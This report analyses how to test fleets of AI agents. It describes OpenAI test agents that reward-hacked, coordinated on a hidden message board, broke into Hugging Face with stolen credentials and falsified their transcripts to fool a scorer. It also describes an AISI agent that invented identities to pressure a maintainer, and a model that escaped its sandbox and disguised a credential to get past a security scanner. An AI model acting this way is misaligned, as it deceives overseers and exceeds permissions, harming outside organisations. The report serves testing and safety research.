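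### Why the agents attacked

Both investigations trace the attack to reward hacking, which means earning a reward or a good score in a way the task's designers did not intend. An ordinary example is finding the answer on a public website instead of working it out.

Impossible tasks gave the agents a strong reason to cheat. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests. These make up only 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible. But the ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be attacked in the intended way. That is more than 22%, so models may have solved some of those tasks by another route.

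Training had also rewarded cheating. In one case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI later reviewed the training runs behind the incident and found that such cheating had become more common as training went on.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Persistence helps with hard tasks, but an agent that never gives up on an impossible task has only illegitimate methods left to try. OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to end up on the message board.

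The tests were also less separate than they seemed. Each agent had its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment, but many of them fetched software from the same service, and nobody had designed that service to hide one user's activity from another. It was a shared environment that the testers had not thought of as one. (How to contain a test properly is a matter for the later section on test design.)

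Finally, OpenAI had removed several safeguards to measure what the models could do. Its released products block dangerous hacking requests, instruct agents to stay within bounds, and can have a second model review risky actions. In preliminary tests after the incident, adding the standard product instructions and software cut the agents' tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. But OpenAI does not report whether the agents in those tests could see others already attacking, which matters because in July one agent's discovery led hundreds to join in.

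### The role of multi-agent training

When OpenAI trains its models to work together, it gives them an official messaging tool that also lets an agent start a few helpers and divide a task among them. But some models also learned during training to use improvised channels when the tool was switched off.

According to OpenAI, this usually began when an agent left notes in a shared place, either as reminders to itself or to test a system. Another agent found the notes, inferred that other agents were present and asked for help. If cooperation improved the result, training reinforced it. OpenAI believes the habit came from using the official tool, because agents that had learned to benefit from cooperation looked for it elsewhere.

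In one training run for the research model, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as passing on data that other agents were not meant to have, rose sharply. OpenAI also trained the model while the first message board was in use, so the model may have learned partly from the board.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from a review of past training. A stronger test would compare the model with one that had the same training without the collaboration tool. Nobody outside OpenAI has checked the explanation, because the agreed scope of the independent investigation excluded how the behaviour arose in training. If the explanation is right, a developer that trains agents to cooperate should also train them to recognize when they are not permitted to cooperate.

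### What the group achieved

A lone agent could not have run some of the group's experiments. An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so it cannot see how the scorer treats that answer. Some agents arranged for information about the scoring to reach the board after their own runs had ended. One of these reports included part of the command that started the scorer, and the remaining agents used it to plan further attempts.

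An agent that ran such an experiment risked failing its own task and gained nothing from the result. The coordinator therefore appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and asked them to volunteer. One agent promised to take part in a test that would probably ruin its task, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its word, arguing that its own score was already lost and that the result would help hundreds of others. The reluctant agent seems to have agreed, although the investigators could not confirm that it took part.

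Failed experiments were useful to the group too. On 9 July, an agent tried to force its own computing environment to restart and never reported back. Over the next ten minutes, other agents concluded that it was gone for good and warned everyone not to repeat the test. An agent working alone would have had no chance to learn from the same mistake.

Several of the agents that volunteered for these sacrifices thought they had little to lose. They expected the scorer to reject them anyway because they had already seen a flag they had not earned, and one concluded that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". But agents also shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and the founder's notes allowed its work to continue after its budget ran out.

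The agents developed quite an elaborate division of labour. They took responsibility for particular jobs, asked one another to hold off on risky changes and set up personal mailboxes. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began proving their identity when they gave important orders.

The group also wasted a lot of effort. Agents overwrote each other's work and confidently predicted restarts that never happened. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then took their silence as consent. By 13 July, the group had not found a general way to fool the scorer, and breaking into Hugging Face had not helped much.

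Wijk and colleagues judge that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached several of the group's milestones alone. That seems right for the experiments that needed one agent to finish while others carried on. It is less certain for the break-in, because neither investigation compared the group with a single agent given the same total budget.

### The agents that held back

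A few agents objected. One recognized that others were uploading malicious data to Hugging Face and decided not to take part. Another kept using stolen credentials but chose not to delete or restart the company's machines, because it thought that would be unethical.

A third agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, and asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access or help), and the first agent obeyed. The vetoing agent appears to be the one that had found the exposed credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers. An agent that firmly objects to deceiving a person can evidently still have few objections to breaking into a company, so testing whether it will do one would be a poor guide to whether it will do the other.

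Many more agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and continued anyway. An automated search of about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, found only three to six cases where an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did. Some thought it was not their job or saw no way to report the problem, and others treated the message board as the proper authority.

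### How much the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. An earlier draft of their report relied on about 285 transcripts, which turned out to contain only about 30% of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI then supplied more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. To check how complete this set was, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked in the set for the agent that sent each one. They found the agent for 99 of them. Given this result, nearly 5% of messages could still have come from agents outside the set, but a large gap is unlikely.

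Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers left most of the reading to AI analysts running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The analysts made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The researchers noticed no lies from the analysts but could not rule them out.

They also warn that the AI summaries may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the group was, which is a reason to treat the more dramatic accounts of teamwork cautiously. The figure of 700 attackers came from an AI classifier, but the message count depends much less on AI judgement.

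Some records were also unreliable because the agents had altered them while preparing to deceive the scorer. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained false entries. The researchers found only small, obvious tests, but they might have missed subtler changes.

OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence dates from 7 July onwards. The investigation therefore left out the earlier message boards in training and another break-in on 19 July, when agents took control of parts of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the published report. The researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the removals they point out.

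### What could a test of one agent have found?

A test of one agent could have revealed its willingness to cheat. The agents were already looking for illegitimate ways to solve their tasks before they met, which is how they discovered the board. They also wrote openly about their plans. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

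But a tester who used only solvable tasks, or who stopped each agent early, might have seen little cheating. A better test would give the agent an impossible task, plenty of time and a chance to break the rules.

As with Anthropic's lying scouts, a tester would need only one real agent to measure part of how agents respond to a group. The tester could write a fake message board where scripted agents propose an attack, then count how often the real agent joins. The same test could show whether the real agent would give up its own task when a stranger asked.

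However, a scripted board contains only what its author thought to include. It could not show that a newcomer would inherit the founder's notes, organize hundreds of agents and appoint recruiters, or how one agent's discovery gave others something to build on.

Agents' chance of joining also changed over time. About 20% of those on the board were taking part in the attack before an agent confirmed the first way to read Hugging Face's data, and participation then climbed above 90%. A tester who measured willingness to join at the earlier stage would have badly underestimated it a few hours later. To estimate how far an attack like this will grow, testers need to know how agents come into contact and how participation spreads between them, as in the earlier model of spread.

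Averages over all the agents would have been even more misleading. "Tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, so the 700 attackers were at most 3.5% of the agents launched. As Anderson noted, the agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so the gap between 3.5% and over 90% does not measure the group's influence.

### The UK institute's runs

Less than two weeks after Hugging Face shut out the last of OpenAI's agents, agents in a British government test also made contact across runs that were meant to be separate. In the test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave seven models a hacking challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations on the internet in 10 of the 122 runs.

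In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The agent acted alone, so a severe incident does not require a fleet.

But one agent also left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with others on the same challenge. It explained how to reuse the accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. AISI had isolated its test machines from the rest of its systems, but the agents still shared the public internet.

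Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) included unauthorized actions, compared with one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%) and none of the 44 runs with the other five models. Mythos 5 was probably more prone to this behaviour than most of the others, but 21% is an unreliable estimate of how often it does this. Most of the 19 unauthorized actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and some later agents built on what an earlier one had left. The nine runs are therefore weaker evidence than nine independent failures would be, so contact between runs can distort a test's results as well as cause harm.

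The conditions were again unusually permissive. AISI had allowed internet access, turned off the developers' filters and given no specific instruction against manipulating people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge legitimately, but agents also misbehaved in other runs where they had everything they needed. AISI is also unsure when the agents understood they were dealing with real people, because some may have believed everything was part of the exercise.

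### Ordinary cheating or a group hazard?

OpenAI's report supports the view that the Hugging Face incident was mainly ordinary reward hacking made worse by persistence. It attributes the attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, agents that worked for a very long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. On this view, a developer should mainly fix the tasks, stop rewarding cheating and restore the safeguards. The Mythos 5 agent that invented several identities is further evidence that persistence alone can lead to serious misconduct.

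The agents' stated motives also seem to support this view. The investigators had AI analysts label the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and each agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
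| Explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Reset the program that the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

Nearly all of them wanted something that might improve their own score, and only about a fifth mentioned helping others. The researchers did not check these labels in detail, so the exact numbers may be wrong.

The two investigations differ, however, on the agents' main motive. OpenAI says they were trying to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues think learning how the scorer worked was more important. The AI analysts named that as the main motive for about 60% of the 100 agents, and finding solutions or records of other attempts for roughly 30%. The motive affects how much the group mattered, because a stolen solution helps only agents with that task, while a way to fool the scorer would have helped everyone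 on the board. Agents with different tasks therefore had a reason to work together.

Ordinary reward hacking also cannot explain why an agent would risk its own score to help strangers. The volunteers that expected to fail had little to lose, but a purely selfish agent would still have had no reason to take part. Reward hacking does not explain how an opportunity one agent found became the main project of hundreds within hours, or why their peers' participation led some agents to continue.

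Reward hacking probably better explains why the agents started the attack, and group behaviour better explains how it became so large. Removing the impossible tasks might well have prevented this incident. But that would be a weak defence on its own, because AISI's agents sometimes broke the rules when a legitimate solution was available, and any large set of tasks is likely to contain impossible ones that nobody has noticed.

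A direct comparison would involve running the same tasks many times, with agents able to communicate in some groups and not in others. Outside researchers cannot do this with the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI has shut it down and encrypted it. They could use GPT-5.6 Sol, but only about 5% of the attackers ran on it, and it may behave differently from the other model in a group. The July attack involved about 700 agents, but they influenced one another, so it is a single observation of what such a group can do.

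## Which risks appear only after days or weeks of running?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not break in until more than two days after the first message on their main board. An eight-hour test that began with that message would have ended before their main coordinator arrived. An agent that runs for longer has more chances to meet a rare trigger, such as an exposed password. It can also change as it runs, by reusing its own mistakes or losing its instructions. Its surroundings change too, partly because earlier work leaves permissions and programs behind.

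### The hazard rate

The hazard rate is the chance that an instance fails in the next hour, given that it has not failed so far. If this rate is a constant h, the share of instances that fail within t hours is

1 − (1 − h)^t

This is the earlier formula for rare failures, with hours in place of tasks. Suppose each of the telephone company's agents has a hazard rate of 0.1% an hour. Then 0.8% of them (1 − 0.999^8) will fail in an eight-hour test, and 51% (1 − 0.999^720) will fail in a 30-day run, which lasts 720 hours. In a fleet of 1,000, that means about eight agents in the test and 513 in the month.

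If the hazard is constant, a tester can make up for short runs by using more instances. Ninety agents that each run for eight hours provide as much information as one that runs for 720 hours. If 1,000 agents each run for eight hours without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 3/8,000 per hour, so at most about 24% would fail within 30 days.

This works only if the 700th hour is no more dangerous than the seventh. Suppose instead that the hazard rises in proportion to how long the agent has been running, so that it equals at after t hours. The hazards up to that time add up to at²/2, and the share of agents that fail is

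1 − e^(−at²/2)

If a is 0.00025, 0.8% of agents again fail during an eight-hour test. But half of them fail within about 75 hours, compared with 29 days under the constant hazard, and hardly any last the month. The short test can distinguish the two fleets only if it produces enough failures to show that most came in the later hours.

Wiping an agent's state every eight hours would bring the 30-day failure rate back down to 51% if the hazard rises because of what the agent has stored, but would prevent no failures if the hazard is constant. Wiping also erases what the agent has stored about its customers, and it doesn't undo changes the agent has made elsewhere.

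### Runs that end early

Some agents finish their work or lose their connection before a test ends. Suppose 100 agents start a 30-day test. Five fail in the first ten days, and 45 others finish their jobs on day 10 without failing. Of the 50 that continue, ten fail by day 30.

In a hypothetical 30-day test of 100 agents, five fail in the first ten days, 45 are stopped at day ten without having failed, and ten of the remaining 50 fail in the next 20 days. Dividing the 15 failures by 100 gives a failure rate of 15%, which is too low because it treats the 45 stopped agents as if they had run safely for the whole month. Leaving them out gives 15/55, or 27%, which is too high because it ignores their ten safe days. A survival curve counts each agent for as long as it ran. The chance of lasting ten days is 95/100, and the chance of lasting the next 20 is 40/50, so the chance of lasting the month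 is 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76, and the estimated failure rate is 24%. The Kaplan–Meier method, standard in medical trials, repeats this calculation at every failure.

The method assumes that the agents that stopped would have been as likely to fail later as the ones that continued. That is doubtful if employees shut down agents that start to behave oddly, and the curve will then look too good. Easy jobs may also finish first, which would make the hazard appear to rise because the remaining agents have harder jobs, even if no agent has changed.

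### Mistakes saved in memory

A persistent agent that saves a false fact can use it again weeks later. *MemDoctor* (2026) measured this by planting errors in an agent's memory. Altered facts raised the agent's failure rate by 43 percentage points, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the altered record. By the end of the dialogue, 80% of the altered facts were still in memory. The harm depended on whether the agent had other evidence to correct the mistake.

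Agents that learn from their own work can also copy an error into new records. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) explains that an agent may retrieve a flawed example, imitate it and save the result as another example.

Deleting the original error may not fix an agent's memory. Many agents save general rules alongside records of their past tasks, and Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) point out in *More Memory, Worse Agents* that tasks done under a bad rule leave records from which the agent can derive the same rule again. They tested several memory designs over ten rounds of updates, with three models and three sets of tasks. In seven of the nine combinations of model and task set, agents that stored both records and rules did worse than agents that stored only records. But agents that stored both did better than agents with no memory in eight of the nine, so the paper's title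 overstates the harm. The evidence that bad rules return this way is only a correlation between earlier and later rules.

Other work suggests that the damage can grow as an agent runs. In *UMEM* (2026), agents kept updating their memories without resetting them. Performance declined under several designs, and the gap between the best and worst designs widened over time. This fits a rising hazard, although a lower score on ordinary tasks is not a safety failure.

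Even accurate memories can be dangerous, so checking each one for false statements would miss some risks. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found cases where harmless past experience turned a safe response into an unsafe one. For example, knowing how to light something can be hazardous in one household task even though it was useful in another.

### Instructions lost in summaries

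An agent's context has limited room. When it is nearly full, the software running the agent usually has a model summarize it, discards the rest and continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction. If the summary omits an instruction that exists nowhere else, the agent loses it.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models on nine tasks. Each task began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, followed by a long stretch of routine work and then a request that would break the rule. With the full history in view, no model broke a rule. After one compaction of that history, models broke the rule in 30% of trials, with rates ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

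The missing rule seems to be the cause. When Chen gave GLM-5.1 a summary without the rule, the model broke the rule 60% of the time, and when Chen restored the rule to the same summary, the rate fell to zero. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) similarly reports that agents lost control in 87% of trials when the summary left out the limits on their authority, and in none when it kept them.

Compaction raised violations of company rules, such as spending limits, by 50 percentage points, but raised violations of general safety norms, such as not revealing secrets, by only 6 points. Developers train models to follow these norms, and that training stays in the weights when the context changes. Red-teaming with a list of harmful requests mostly tests the norms, so it would reveal little about whether an agent still follows a £40 refund limit after three weeks.

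Chen used very short summaries, which probably exaggerates the problem. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied more realistic work, including tasks where agents had to recreate a program under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Some of this rise may have occurred because the models that left out more rules also compacted more often, and so produced more of the later summaries. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 rules on average, while those by Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51.

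*The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with instructions to keep safety rules when it compressed its notes. The model kept 53% of the rules after one round of compression and 10% by the fifth.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions that contained 269 instructions from users. The next compaction summary kept 81% of them. It lost only 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work. An agent can often recover what to build by rereading its files, whereas instructions about how to work may exist only in the conversation. This may explain why the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed when the researchers forced earlier compaction. A tester who looked only at the finished work could miss the loss of these instructions.

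However, the agents that cheated in these tests started cheating before their first compaction, so forgetting the rules cannot explain why they started. Forgetting is also easy to fix. Chen's agents stopped breaking the rules when the software restored the original rule after each compaction, which took only about 47 tokens.

### Goals that drift

An agent can also drift from its goal while the original instruction is still in its context. Arike and colleagues measured this in *Technical Report* (2025), with agents that worked through more than 100,000 tokens. All of them drifted more when they had to adapt over a long period under pressure to change their goal. One apparent cause was that the agents increasingly continued patterns from their own history.

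*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the stock-trading part of that work with newer models. The agent had to maximize profit while news and messages pushed it towards companies with low emissions. Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted, but the newer models barely did.

The researchers then had the newer models take over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. In another version, where the goal changed partway through, several models bought the right shares with new money but kept the wrong ones they already held.

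The first result is only mildly reassuring, because thirty steps are few compared with weeks of work. The second result matters for upgrades, because if the telephone company replaces its agents' model but keeps their notes, the new instances may continue the old ones' bad habits. A test of the new model with an empty memory would miss this.

### What agents leave behind

Suppose a manager raises one agent's refund limit from £40 to £400 for a difficult case and forgets to lower it. Nothing goes wrong that day. After six months of such exceptions, many agents may have permissions they no longer need, so any later mistake can cost more.

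In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) saw side effects build up in this way. They gave six persistent agents their own virtual machines, email accounts and memory files, and let them run commands freely. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, 20 researchers tried to make them misbehave.

When a researcher asked one agent to monitor a file, it started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. Other agents recorded every conversation with a researcher who had asked to be remembered, and the file grew each time. Two agents told to answer each other's messages did so for at least nine days. Their conversation used only about 60,000 tokens, which is little for an agent. But if each of 1,000 agents left two endless programs running every week, 8,000 would be running after four weeks.

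An agent caused more serious trouble after it saved a link to a document that someone else could edit. A researcher had persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for its chat server and to keep the link in its memory. The researcher later added new instructions to the document, and the agent followed them: it tried to make other agents shut down and removed people from the server. A test that ended when the agent saved the link would have missed this, because the document was still harmless at that point.

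Shapira and colleagues showed that these failures can happen but did not aim to estimate how often. People prompted most of the agents' actions, and scheduled tasks often failed to start, so the agents did not work independently for the full two weeks. Several of the worst failures also did not require a long run. For instance, one agent refused to reveal a social security number but then forwarded the email that contained it. Ordinary red-teaming could have found this failure in a single conversation.

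### Surroundings that change

An agent's memory can become wrong even if it was right when the agent saved it. A telephone company might change its refund policy in March while its agent still relies on a note from January. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment where some agents added entries to their memory but never removed any. Once earlier facts had reversed, these agents did worse than agents with no memory. Removing contradicted entries kept answers accurate.

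Testers can reveal this problem only by changing something partway through the test, such as a price or a manager's authority, and seeing whether the agent notices.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the clearest case of a developer missing such failures before deployment. OpenAI gave a limited number of staff access to a model built to work on its own for very long periods, then paused access after the model misbehaved in ways that the existing tests had not captured.

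In one case, the model had to improve the training of a small language model and report its results only on Slack, the company's chat service. The task's public instructions said to post results on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published its work. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other participants had already copied the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

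In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised the login credential it was using and wrote openly that it was doing so to get past the scanner.

The first failure took an hour rather than days, well within the length of an eight-hour test. It required a model that would keep trying and a task that gave it a reason to leave the sandbox. The number of attempts may therefore be a better measure of exposure than the number of hours.

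OpenAI built new tests from these incidents and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs. Training the model to remember instructions kept it well behaved for longer, which supports the laboratory evidence on lost instructions.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by recreating a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model found that a computing resource had disappeared and began logging into other machines without a good reason.

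OpenAI gives no numbers for this comparison, and it acknowledges that chance or an imperfect reconstruction could explain why the model doesn't repeat an action. A stronger check would replay each situation many times with and without the safeguards. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention over several weeks after it restored limited access. This is encouraging, but OpenAI published the claim on the same day that it connected its own test agents with the attack on Hugging Face, so the claim presumably covers only the monitored internal use.

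### A year of running a shop

Vending-Bench 2, the single-agent test behind the price-fixing experiments, is one of the longest simulated tests. It covers a year of business, including dishonest suppliers and late deliveries, and takes many millions of tokens. According to Epoch AI, each model's main score is an average over five runs. That average is a poor guide to the hazard rate, because a model that usually makes large profits but goes bankrupt in one run could score as well as one that makes a steady, modest profit. Five runs are also too few to estimate how often a model collapses.

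Results have improved. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro in the simulation. In the July 2026 competition between models, Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times. The broken agreements in that competition showed that a high profit doesn't mean a model behaved well.

Anthropic and Andon Labs ran a real version called Project Vend. In the first phase, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, including its stock and prices. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, the agent lost money and became confused about its identity, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes for almost nothing. In the second phase, Anthropic added a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. Weeks with a negative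 profit margin largely disappeared, but legal problems and manipulation by customers remained.

Futurism reports that a similar kiosk in a newspaper's offices started with $1,000, with one agent running it and another acting as chief executive. The business was ruined after it bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

During Project Vend's second phase, Anthropic introduced newer models and better tools and kept changing the setup, so the project's later profits do not show that agents become more reliable as they run. To measure the effect of running time, a tester would have to keep the model and tools fixed and compare, for example, an agent's fourth week with its first.

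### Testing for slow failures

The most direct way to test for these risks is to run agents for as long as customers will. By the rule of three, a tester needs to run about 300 agents for 30 days without a failure to show that fewer than 1% fail within a month. With enough computers, all 300 can run at once, but the test still takes a month. If an agent fails on day 29 and the developer retrains the model, the test has to start again. A six-month test would delay the release by at least that long, and the tools and websites the agents use might have changed by then.

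Simulated time makes tests shorter. In Vending-Bench 2, for example, the agent doesn't have to wait for real deliveries. But a simulation includes only the changes its designers thought of.

A tester can also save an agent's state on day 20 and restart many copies from that point. Saving ten agents and running 30 copies of each for another ten days produces 300 runs but only ten histories, and copies with the same bad note may all fail together. The saved state also leaves out the outside world, including customers who would have replied and websites that have since changed. Menon and colleagues' handovers are a useful variant because they show how a new model responds to an old model's history, though not how often the new model would get into that situation by itself.

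Accelerated ageing saves more time. The tester fills a new agent's memory with invented notes from six months of work, or makes the agent summarize its context (compaction) unusually often. Salle and colleagues made compaction more frequent by lowering the limit that triggers it from 380,000 tokens to 160,000. The GPT models then compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average, up from about twice at most.

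Engineers age machine parts in a similar way by heating them. Both methods work only if the extra stress causes the same failures as ordinary use, at a rate the tester can convert to the ordinary rate. When Chen cut summaries from 300 words to 15, violations rose from 7% to 28%, so the result depends heavily on the setting the tester chooses. Invented notes may also lack the contradictions and half-finished jobs that confuse an agent after six months.

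Repeated probes can show when an agent changes. A tester might ask for a forbidden £400 refund on days 1, 5, 10 and 20, and record when the agent first agrees. But each request may affect later results, because it may remind the agent of the rule or the agent may save the exchange in its memory. The tester can avoid this by probing a copy of the agent and then deleting the copy, as long as the copy cannot change anything the original will later read.

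## What changes when the instances drive cars or control robots?

A tester can copy a software agent, ask the copy for a forbidden refund and then delete it, but can't do the same with a van on the road. Suppose the telephone company lets its agents drive 50 repair vans. A collision couldn't be undone, and the vans would also compete for space. Stopping to let the other vehicle through would be the right choice in a test where one van meets a human driver, but if two of the vans meet in a narrow lane, both may stop and stay stuck.

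The vans also depend on the same maps, mobile network, depot, electricity supply, and remote staff, who help when the software's confidence is low. A failure in any of these, or a faulty software update, can affect all 50 vans at once. The best evidence about such failures comes from robotaxis, which are self-driving taxis with nobody at the wheel.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the driving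 software mostly worked.

In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported few problems in the first hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above their usual volume, answers slowed, and some cars waited at dark junctions for a reply. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and after more than 96% of them the car drove on by itself.

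The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that seems to be the number of stops, not vehicles. It also reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and that at least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and holding up firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The Voice of San Francisco reported that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants. The city's emergency department called the company's hotline 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold.

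Waiting times can rise sharply once requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. Suppose remote staff can answer ten requests a minute, and each car sends one request for every 50 minutes it drives in a blackout. With 400 cars, the staff receive about eight requests a minute and keep up. With 800 cars, they would receive 16, so a queue forms. A waiting car sends no new requests, so the queue stops growing when 300 cars are waiting and the other 500 are sending ten requests a minute. Each car then waits about 30 minutes for an answer.

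A test of one car would have shown that it sometimes asks for help, but not that it might wait half an hour for it. But Waymo could have made a rough forecast of the delays without testing 800 cars, using the rate of requests from a few cars in a simulated blackout, the size of the fleet and the number of staff. Outsiders can't make that forecast because Waymo declined to tell the city how many cars it has for each remote operator.

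Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies autonomous vehicles, called the episode a failure of operational management, according to Fortune (2025). That seems right, although the software made the staffing problem much worse by having cars wait in the junction. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith argues for a minimum standard for the "minimal risk condition", the safe state that a car should reach when it can't continue. Stopping in a lane is a poor fallback when hundreds of cars do it, though it may be reasonable for one.

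Waymo says it chose its confirmation rules during early deployment and is now adapting them to a larger fleet. It has added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to tell the cars that a district has lost power, which should reduce the number of requests.

### The stoppage in Wuhan

A similar failure in China happened without a power cut. On the evening of 31 March 2026, Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the technology company Baidu, began stopping on main roads in Wuhan. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) quotes a traffic officer's count of at least 100 vehicles. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) reports that some stopped in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads. Police reported no injuries, but videos appeared to show other vehicles rear-ending some of the robotaxis.

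*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger whose 20-minute journey took nearly two hours. Customer service didn't answer him. After about half an hour, a recorded message attributed the problem to a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after someone responded to its emergency button. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's central system than suffered a fault in their driving software.

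If Zhu is right, a tester could have found part of the problem by cutting one car's connection on a closed road and watching whether it pulled over. That test would not have shown why 100 cars lost contact at once, or how long each would wait when every passenger was calling for help. The cause remains uncertain. According to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026), neither Baidu nor the government had published details by late July. Regulators stopped issuing new robotaxi licences in April, reviewed the whole industry, and then gradually resumed.

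### One update for every car

A flaw in how Waymo's cars treated school buses was much easier to find with a single vehicle. American drivers must stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some of Waymo's cars stopped for a bus and then moved again too early. A tester with one car and one bus could have seen this, provided the test continued after the car first stopped and recreated the circumstances that led it to move.

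The size of the fleet determined how far the flaw spread. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* traces it to software in use from the 20 August 2025 release until the 5 November release. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo could also send the repair to all of them, and it finished by 17 November, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025). Fleet-wide updates are an advantage when they work, because a human driver who learns to wait for a bus doesn't teach other drivers to do the same.

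This repair did not solve the problem. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, and Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that five came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the repair, but that can't explain the further incidents on 12 and 14 January 2026, which the NTSB, the US agency that investigates accidents, is examining.

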